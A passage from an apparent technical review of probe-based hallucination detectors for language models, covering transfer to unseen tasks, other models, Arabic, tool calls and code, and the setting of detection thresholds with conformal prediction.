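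A probe trained on correctness can follow the model's judgement instead. Suppose that correctness shifts the first coordinate of the hidden state by ±1, and the model's judgement shifts the second by ±2. If judgement and correctness agree on nearly all the training answers, the mass-mean direction is close to (1, 2).

| Answer | Model's judgement | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
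| right | accepts | (1, 2) | 5 |
| right | rejects | (1, −2) | −3 |
| wrong | accepts | (−1, 2) | 3 |
| wrong | rejects | (−1, −2) | −5 |

The probe works perfectly when judgement and correctness agree, but it scores the wrong answer higher when they disagree, because the judgement has the larger effect on the hidden state.

Lu found this pattern in real models. Lu trained mass-mean probes only on correctness labels from one task and tested them on the other. In all eight tests (four models, two directions of transfer), the probes ranked wrong answers that the model accepted above right answers that it rejected. As detectors of correctness, they would have had an AUROC of only 0.13 to 0.43 on these answers.

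Lu also estimated separate directions for the model's judgement and for correctness. The judgement direction from one task predicted the model's judgement on the other with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, which is worse than chance. The difference remained after adjusting for output probability and answer length.

A correctness direction that ranks answers backwards suggests that Lu's method did not fully separate correctness from the model's judgement. The method divides judgements into "yes" and "no", but a model may endorse right answers more strongly than wrong ones even when it says "yes" to both, so the supposed correctness direction could still contain some of the model's judgement.

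The experiment covers only confident judgements on questions to which the model gave both right and wrong answers, so it does not show how often judgement and correctness conflict in ordinary use. If they seldom conflict, a probe that follows the model's judgement still detects most errors. However, it misses wrong answers that the model judges correct, and it may be no more useful than asking the model for its judgement, which worked slightly better than Cho and colleagues' pooled probe on Qwen2-7B.

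### Settings chosen on the test task

Even a method that trains no classifier can depend on labels from the test task. ReDeEP's settings include how to weigh its two measurements. Dubanowska and colleagues tested it with Llama-3-8B on Dolly, another dataset of responses based on a source text. Its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly but 0.50, which is chance level, with settings tuned for RAGTruth, so all of its apparent ability on Dolly depended on labelled examples from Dolly.

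Choosing the best layer after seeing the test results can also create an apparent signal where none exists. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of about

√(201 / (12 × 100 × 100)) = 0.041.

The best of 28 useless probes would score about 0.58 on average if their errors were independent. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but the best of even five independent probes would score 0.55. With 1,000 answers of each kind, the best of 28 scores only 0.53. More test data reduces the role of luck in picking a layer, but a task used to pick the layer still does not count as unseen.

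### The minimum design for a claim of generality

The test tasks must be strictly unseen, so their labels can't be used even to choose the layer or the threshold. They must also differ from the training tasks in kind (for example, arithmetic or summarization after training on factual questions), in answer format, and in the source of the wrong answers. Ideally, the model under test writes all the answers itself.

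Testing on several unseen tasks is necessary, because thousands of answers from one task do not show how much performance varies between tasks. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.10 across unseen tasks, the standard error of its average is about 0.06 with three randomly chosen tasks and 0.02 with 25.

Each score should also be compared with a ceiling and baselines on the same task. The ceiling is the score of a task-specific probe with the same design, trained on plenty of labelled answers. The baselines should include the model's output probabilities, its own verdict on the answer, and text-only and length-only classifiers trained on the same tasks as the probe being tested.

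Suppose that a pooled probe scores 0.72 on an unseen task, the task-specific probe scores 0.92, and the output probabilities score 0.70. The pooled probe improves on chance (0.5) by 0.22 out of a possible 0.42, or about half. It improves on the output probabilities by 0.02 out of a possible 0.22, or 9%. The second figure matters to a user who already has the probabilities.

Finally, a study should report all these scores and the share of wrong answers for every task before giving an average. An average of 0.70 could come from ten tasks at 0.70, or from five at 0.90 and five at 0.50, and in the second case the detector is useless on half the tasks.

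## Tests closer to use and the choice of threshold

In use, a detector would have to handle long answers, text in several languages, calls to software tools, and computer code. Researchers have tested probes on all of these, but the meaning of a good result depends on what they changed between training and testing. Probes work much better on text from an unfamiliar language model than on an unfamiliar kind of problem. A probe that ranks a new task's answers well still needs a threshold, which nobody can set reliably without labelled answers from that task.

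### Invented details in long answers

A page-long answer about a court case may contain fifty correct details and three invented ones, and a single label for the whole answer would not show which are invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled individual details. They asked five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial model with access to web search, then picked out names, dates, figures and citations and checked each one. A detail counted as a hallucination if the search contradicted or could not confirm it.

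These labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the team planted errors in rewritten passages from Wikipedia, the labelling method caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The linear probe reads every token's hidden state at about 95% of the model's depth, and a detail's score is the highest score among its tokens. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the language model's layers. The table gives the AUROC of both, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, computed from ten samples, is a baseline.

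| Test data | New at test time | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | questions | 0.719, 0.714 | 0.854, 0.867 | 0.894, 0.905 |
| TriviaQA | questions | 0.910, 0.810 | 0.918, 0.948 | 0.965, 0.983 |
| HealthBench (long answers) | source of the questions | 0.654, 0.604 | 0.856, 0.873 | 0.896, 0.906 |
| MATH | task | 0.852, 0.793 | 0.845, 0.864 | 0.885, 0.875 |

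HealthBench contains medical questions, but medicine was one of the training subjects. The TriviaQA scores are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

The result on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is one of the best for an unseen task. The probes learned from invented names and dates, yet they ranked wrong solutions above right ones about 85% of the time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, semantic entropy, which needs no training on labelled answers, did slightly better than the linear probe. The scoring may also have helped the probes. Solutions have no separate details to score, so the team used the highest token score in the whole solution, and a longer solution has more chances to produce a high one. If longer solutions are more often wrong, length alone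 would raise the AUROC. Length can't be the whole explanation, because single-token entropy, scored by the same rule, reached only 0.782 and 0.689. The comparison includes neither a length baseline nor a probe trained on MATH, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

Obeso and colleagues also tested transfer between short and long answers. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA. On long answers, the TriviaQA probes scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes, however many trivia questions their training included. Short questions are much cheaper to label, but they can't replace long answers in training.

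### Text written by another model

A probe normally reads the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, but it can also judge another model's text if its own model reads that text. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe for each of their five models and tested it on the answers of the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the model's own answers. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) studied models with up to 405 billion parameters, far above the usual range, and also report that probes on smaller open models can judge text from other models.

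*Grounding Probes* uses this arrangement as standard. One model, the "observer", reads the source passages, the question and the finished response. A linear probe takes as input the observer's hidden states, averaged over the response. The observer generates no text, so the response can come from a commercial model whose internals only the company can access.

The researchers trained the probes on RAGTruth, which contains responses by six models to the same prompts. To measure how much performance drops on text from an unfamiliar model, they removed one model's responses from the training data and tested the probe on them. In the strictest version, they also excluded the test prompts from training. The AUROC fell by only 0.003 on average, and the researchers estimated that the loss was at most about 0.02.

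Changing the dataset reduced performance much more. The next table shows the range across four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all trained only on RAGTruth. The second set of responses came from HaluEval.

| Kind of response | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.86–0.87 | 0.84–0.94 |
| Summaries | 0.77–0.84 | 0.64–0.70 |
| Business descriptions | 0.86–0.88 | not included |
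| Dialogue | not included | 0.68–0.80 |

Dialogue is the only unseen task here, but the probes' scores also fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on summaries, a familiar task. The high scores on HaluEval's questions may be partly due to the unusual length of its hallucinated answers. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's questions, so the probes could have learned from that dataset to treat length as a sign of hallucination.

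The best observer's headline score of 0.894 on RAGTruth is also inflated, because it pools three tasks with different error rates. The same probe averages 0.859 when the tasks are scored separately.

Transfer across models thus differs from transfer across tasks. When a different model writes the text but nothing else changes, the probe still reads the hidden states of the same model as before, and the questions, format and labelling rules stay the same. The direction it has learned will therefore probably still work. A new task can change the questions, format and labelling rules, even though the probe still reads the same model.

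An observer model also has no direct access to the writer model's uncertainty, so it has to rely on the text and its own knowledge. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, larger models were better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to judge. The researchers suggest that a small model may lack facts that a large one gets right. Transfer across models is still useful because developers can label one model's answers and reuse the labels for another, but it doesn't show how well a detector trained on trivia will work on arithmetic.

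### Another language

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated TruthfulQA into Arabic. Six models with about 4 to 14 billion parameters answered both the English and Arabic versions of the 772 questions that remained after translation, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

Their detector is a small neural network. Its inputs are measures of how much the hidden states and the attention change from layer to layer, plus statistics of the output probabilities, rather than the hidden states themselves. For transfer between languages, the team rescaled each input separately in each language so that its distribution was the same in both. This requires a batch of answers in the new language but no labels.

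| Model | English test, trained on English | English test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on Arabic | Arabic test, trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Silma | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Ministral | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

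Testing detectors on a different language from the one they were trained on lowered the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.58 on English answers and from 0.75 to 0.63 on Arabic ones. The AUROC of Phi-4-mini's detector barely fell, while that of Silma's fell below chance in both directions. Allam and Silma are the two models built mainly for Arabic, and Alansari and colleagues suggest that such models represent Arabic and English less similarly. This is plausible, but with only two such models it remains a guess.

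The team also tested transfer between the Arabic TruthfulQA and HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions. Detectors trained on TruthfulQA did slightly better on HalluScore than detectors trained on HalluScore itself, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.68. The evidence is weak because some models got nearly every HalluScore question wrong. Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 of 0.978 on HalluScore in every run, the same score it would get by flagging all 206 test answers if only nine were right. With nine right answers, the standard error of an AUROC is about 0.10, so the rise from 0.57 to 0.72 for this model could be chance. The change of dataset was also small by the standards of this literature, since both contain general questions with free-form answers.

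### Tool calls

Language models increasingly operate other software by writing structured commands, for example to look up a flight or query a database. In this setting, a hallucination is an incorrect command. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 problems that required such commands, then trained linear probes on the hidden states of the models that got more than about 80% right.

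Yeats and colleagues tested the probes on kinds of error that were absent from training. In one experiment, they trained the probes on wrong values, missing parameters and unreadable commands, then tested them on unnecessary calls, invented tools or parameters, and values of the wrong type. The AUROC exceeded 0.75 for many models, both in this setup and when the training and test errors were swapped. It was 0.05 to 0.10 higher for the largest models than for those with about 8 billion parameters. Yeats and colleagues conclude that the probes capture a general notion of an incorrect call.

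A less interesting explanation is that error rates differ between programming languages. The problems involve tools for three languages, and the reported AUROCs pool them. Llama-3.3-70B got about 96% of the Python calls right, but only 76% of the JavaScript calls and 58% of the Java calls. A rule that ranks every Java call as most suspect, then every JavaScript call, then every Python call would have an AUROC of 0.78 for this model over all kinds of error. A probe could easily recognize the programming language, and that ability would carry over to any kind of error that is more common in Java. Separate AUROCs for each language would show whether this explanation is right.

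The test sets were small as well. Llama-3.3-70B made only about 28 errors of the second group.

### Computer code

Campos and colleagues varied the programming language and the benchmark. They used the probe to predict either whether a program passes its tests or whether the model's own "Yes" or "No" verdict on the program is right. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B. "Output" is a baseline that uses only the probability of the model's verdict.

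| Training and test data | Program: probe | Program: output | Verdict: probe | Verdict: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| New programming language | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| LiveCodeBench, trained on the same | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| LiveCodeBench, trained on BigCodeBench | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| BigCodeBench, trained on the same | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
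| BigCodeBench, trained on LiveCodeBench | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that use existing software libraries. The probe always beats the output probability on data similar to its training data, but most of its lead disappears in a new programming language. On LiveCodeBench, a probe trained on BigCodeBench is clearly worse than the output probability, which is available without a probe, and its verdicts are close to chance.

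A probe applied to the hidden state before the model had written any code scored 0.89 on programs in the same language, as high as a probe applied after the program was finished. This is further evidence that the probes mainly detect hard problems.

Campos and colleagues also tried to find a more stable part of the hidden state. They searched for six directions along which copying the hidden state's component from one program to another would also carry over the model's verdict. A probe restricted to those directions scored 0.73 on verdicts in a new programming language, against 0.67 for the ordinary probe. The restricted probe did not help on gpt-oss-20b, the study's other model, and it scored 0.49 in transfer from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

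### Good ranking, wrong alarms

As in the simple model, shifting all the scores in a new task by the same amount leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts a fixed threshold in the wrong place. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that the probe classifies 30% of the wrong answers in the training tasks as right. If scores are normally distributed and every answer in a new task scores one standard deviation higher, the probe classifies 68% of the wrong answers in that task as right. If every answer scores one standard deviation lower, this falls to 6%, but the probe also rejects many more right answers.

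When a model hallucinates less often, a larger share of the alarms will also be false, even if the probe's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. Obeso and colleagues' best probes catch about 70% of the invented details in long answers and raise false alarms on 10% of the correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 details are invented, that gives 210 correct alarms and 70 false ones. If only 30 are invented, it gives 21 correct alarms and 97 false ones. *Grounding Probes* reports a result that fits this pattern. On text from two models that seldom hallucinated, its probe had a low F1 of about 0.40, but it still ranked their responses with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82.

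Even on familiar data, probes that catch most incorrect tool calls also flag many correct ones. To detect 90% of the incorrect calls, Yeats and colleagues' probes had to flag about 34% of the correct calls for 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion parameters. If one call in ten is incorrect, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model would flag 90 incorrect calls and about 306 correct ones out of 1,000.

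Obeso and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B answer SimpleQA questions, replacing its answer with "I don't know" as soon as the detector's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With stricter thresholds, a larger share of the remaining answers was correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers.

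### Split conformal prediction

Azizian and colleagues looked for a threshold that comes with a guarantee. They wanted the probe to endorse at most 30% of wrong answers:

P(f(h) > τ | wrong) ≤ α, with α = 0.30,

where f(h) = θ·h + b is the probe's score and τ is the threshold. Split conformal prediction is a standard way to choose τ:

1. Split the labelled answers into a training part and a calibration part, and train the probe on the first.
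2. Take the n wrong answers in the calibration part and compute their scores.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and set τ to the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Endorse a new answer only if its score is higher than τ.

With nine wrong answers and α = 0.30, k is 10 × 0.7 = 7. If their scores are −2.1, −1.6, −1.2, −0.9, −0.5, −0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5, the threshold is the seventh score, 0.4.

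The guarantee follows from ranking a new wrong answer together with the nine. If the new one comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top three, so the probe classifies it as correct with a probability of 3/10.

The argument holds even for a poor probe. A probe that scores answers at random would also accept 30% of the wrong answers, along with 30% of the right ones. The method controls how often wrong answers are accepted, but the number of right answers accepted depends on how well the probe ranks them.

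The argument requires the new answer and the calibration answers to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. This assumption fails if the calibration answers are trivia and the new one is arithmetic. Wrong arithmetic answers may tend to score higher than wrong trivia answers, so the new answer may land in the top three far more often than three times in ten. More calibration answers from the old tasks don't help, because they only estimate the old tasks' threshold more precisely.

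### A threshold meant to hold for most tasks

The multi-task variant, which Azizian and colleagues took from *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning* (Park and colleagues, 2022), treats whole tasks, instead of single answers, as the random draws. In a simplified version, each calibration task gets the threshold at which the probe endorses 30% of that task's wrong answers. Suppose six tasks need thresholds of −0.4, 0.0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6. Applying the earlier rule to these gives position 7 × 0.7 = 4.9, rounded up to 5, so the common threshold is 0.9. If a seventh task comes from the same source as the six, the chance that 0.9 is strict enough for it is at least 5/7.

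This threshold is much stricter than the one in the middle of the list because it must also suit the difficult tasks. Its guarantee, like Dwork and colleagues' theorem, assumes that the new task comes from the same source as the old ones, and choosing public datasets cannot ensure that.

Six tasks are too few for the method, so Azizian and colleagues split the calibration tasks at random into pieces of 1,000 answers and treated each piece as a task. Two random pieces of TriviaQA are nearly alike, so adding pieces doesn't show how much an entirely new task can differ.

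### What the thresholds achieved

The researchers held out each of the seven datasets in turn, trained a probe on the other six, calibrated the threshold without using the held-out dataset, and tested on it. The table shows averages over the seven held-out datasets. The third column gives the 80th percentile across them, which shows how far off a threshold can be on an unfavourable dataset.

| Threshold | Wrong answers endorsed | Wrong answers endorsed, 80th percentile | Right answers endorsed |
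|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (the probe's default) | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Split conformal | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Multi-task conformal | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

For 1,000 answers of which 600 are right, these average rates translate into the following counts.

| Threshold | Right answers endorsed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers endorsed | Wrong answers rejected | Share of endorsed answers that are right |
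|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 312 | 288 | 136 | 264 | 70% |
| Split conformal | 336 | 264 | 100 | 300 | 77% |
| Multi-task conformal | 144 | 456 | 36 | 364 | 80% |

A user who trusted every answer would be right 60% of the time. The multi-task threshold raises this to 80% among the answers it accepts, but it rejects three quarters of the right answers. It rejects 64 more wrong answers than split conformal prediction does, but also 192 more right ones. That may be worthwhile where a wrong answer does serious harm, but a detector that accepts only 180 answers in 1,000 is of little use for most other purposes.

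Split conformal prediction endorses more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than the plain threshold does. Raising the threshold on every dataset would endorse fewer answers of both kinds, and lowering it would endorse more of both, so the method must have raised the threshold for some held-out datasets and lowered it for others, unless the probes themselves differed. Balanced accuracy rises from 59% to about 66%, which closes more than half of the 11-point gap between these probes and Liu and colleagues' pooled probe on unseen tasks. The choice of threshold therefore helps to explain the gap, and the better threshold was chosen without labels from the new task.

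The average of 0.25 across seven tasks is below the target of 0.30, but it doesn't show that the guarantee would hold for a user's one new task. At the 80th percentile, split conformal prediction endorsed 47% of the wrong answers, or 188 of the 400 in the example. The multi-task threshold kept the rate below the target even at that percentile.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the loss of right answers to probe directions that no longer match the new task. Poor ranking explains part of the loss. In the simple model, when two probes each endorse 9% of wrong answers, the one with an AUROC of 0.92 endorses 74% of right answers and the one with an AUROC of 0.76 endorses 37%. The rest of the loss comes from using one threshold for tasks whose scores lie at different levels.

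Labelled answers from the new task would fix the second problem. Calibrating on 50 wrong answers from that task restores the guarantee, and the actual rate would then typically be within about 0.06 of the target. If 60% of the model's answers are right, finding 50 wrong ones means labelling about 125. But the task is then no longer unseen, and the probe still ranks answers on that task as poorly as before.
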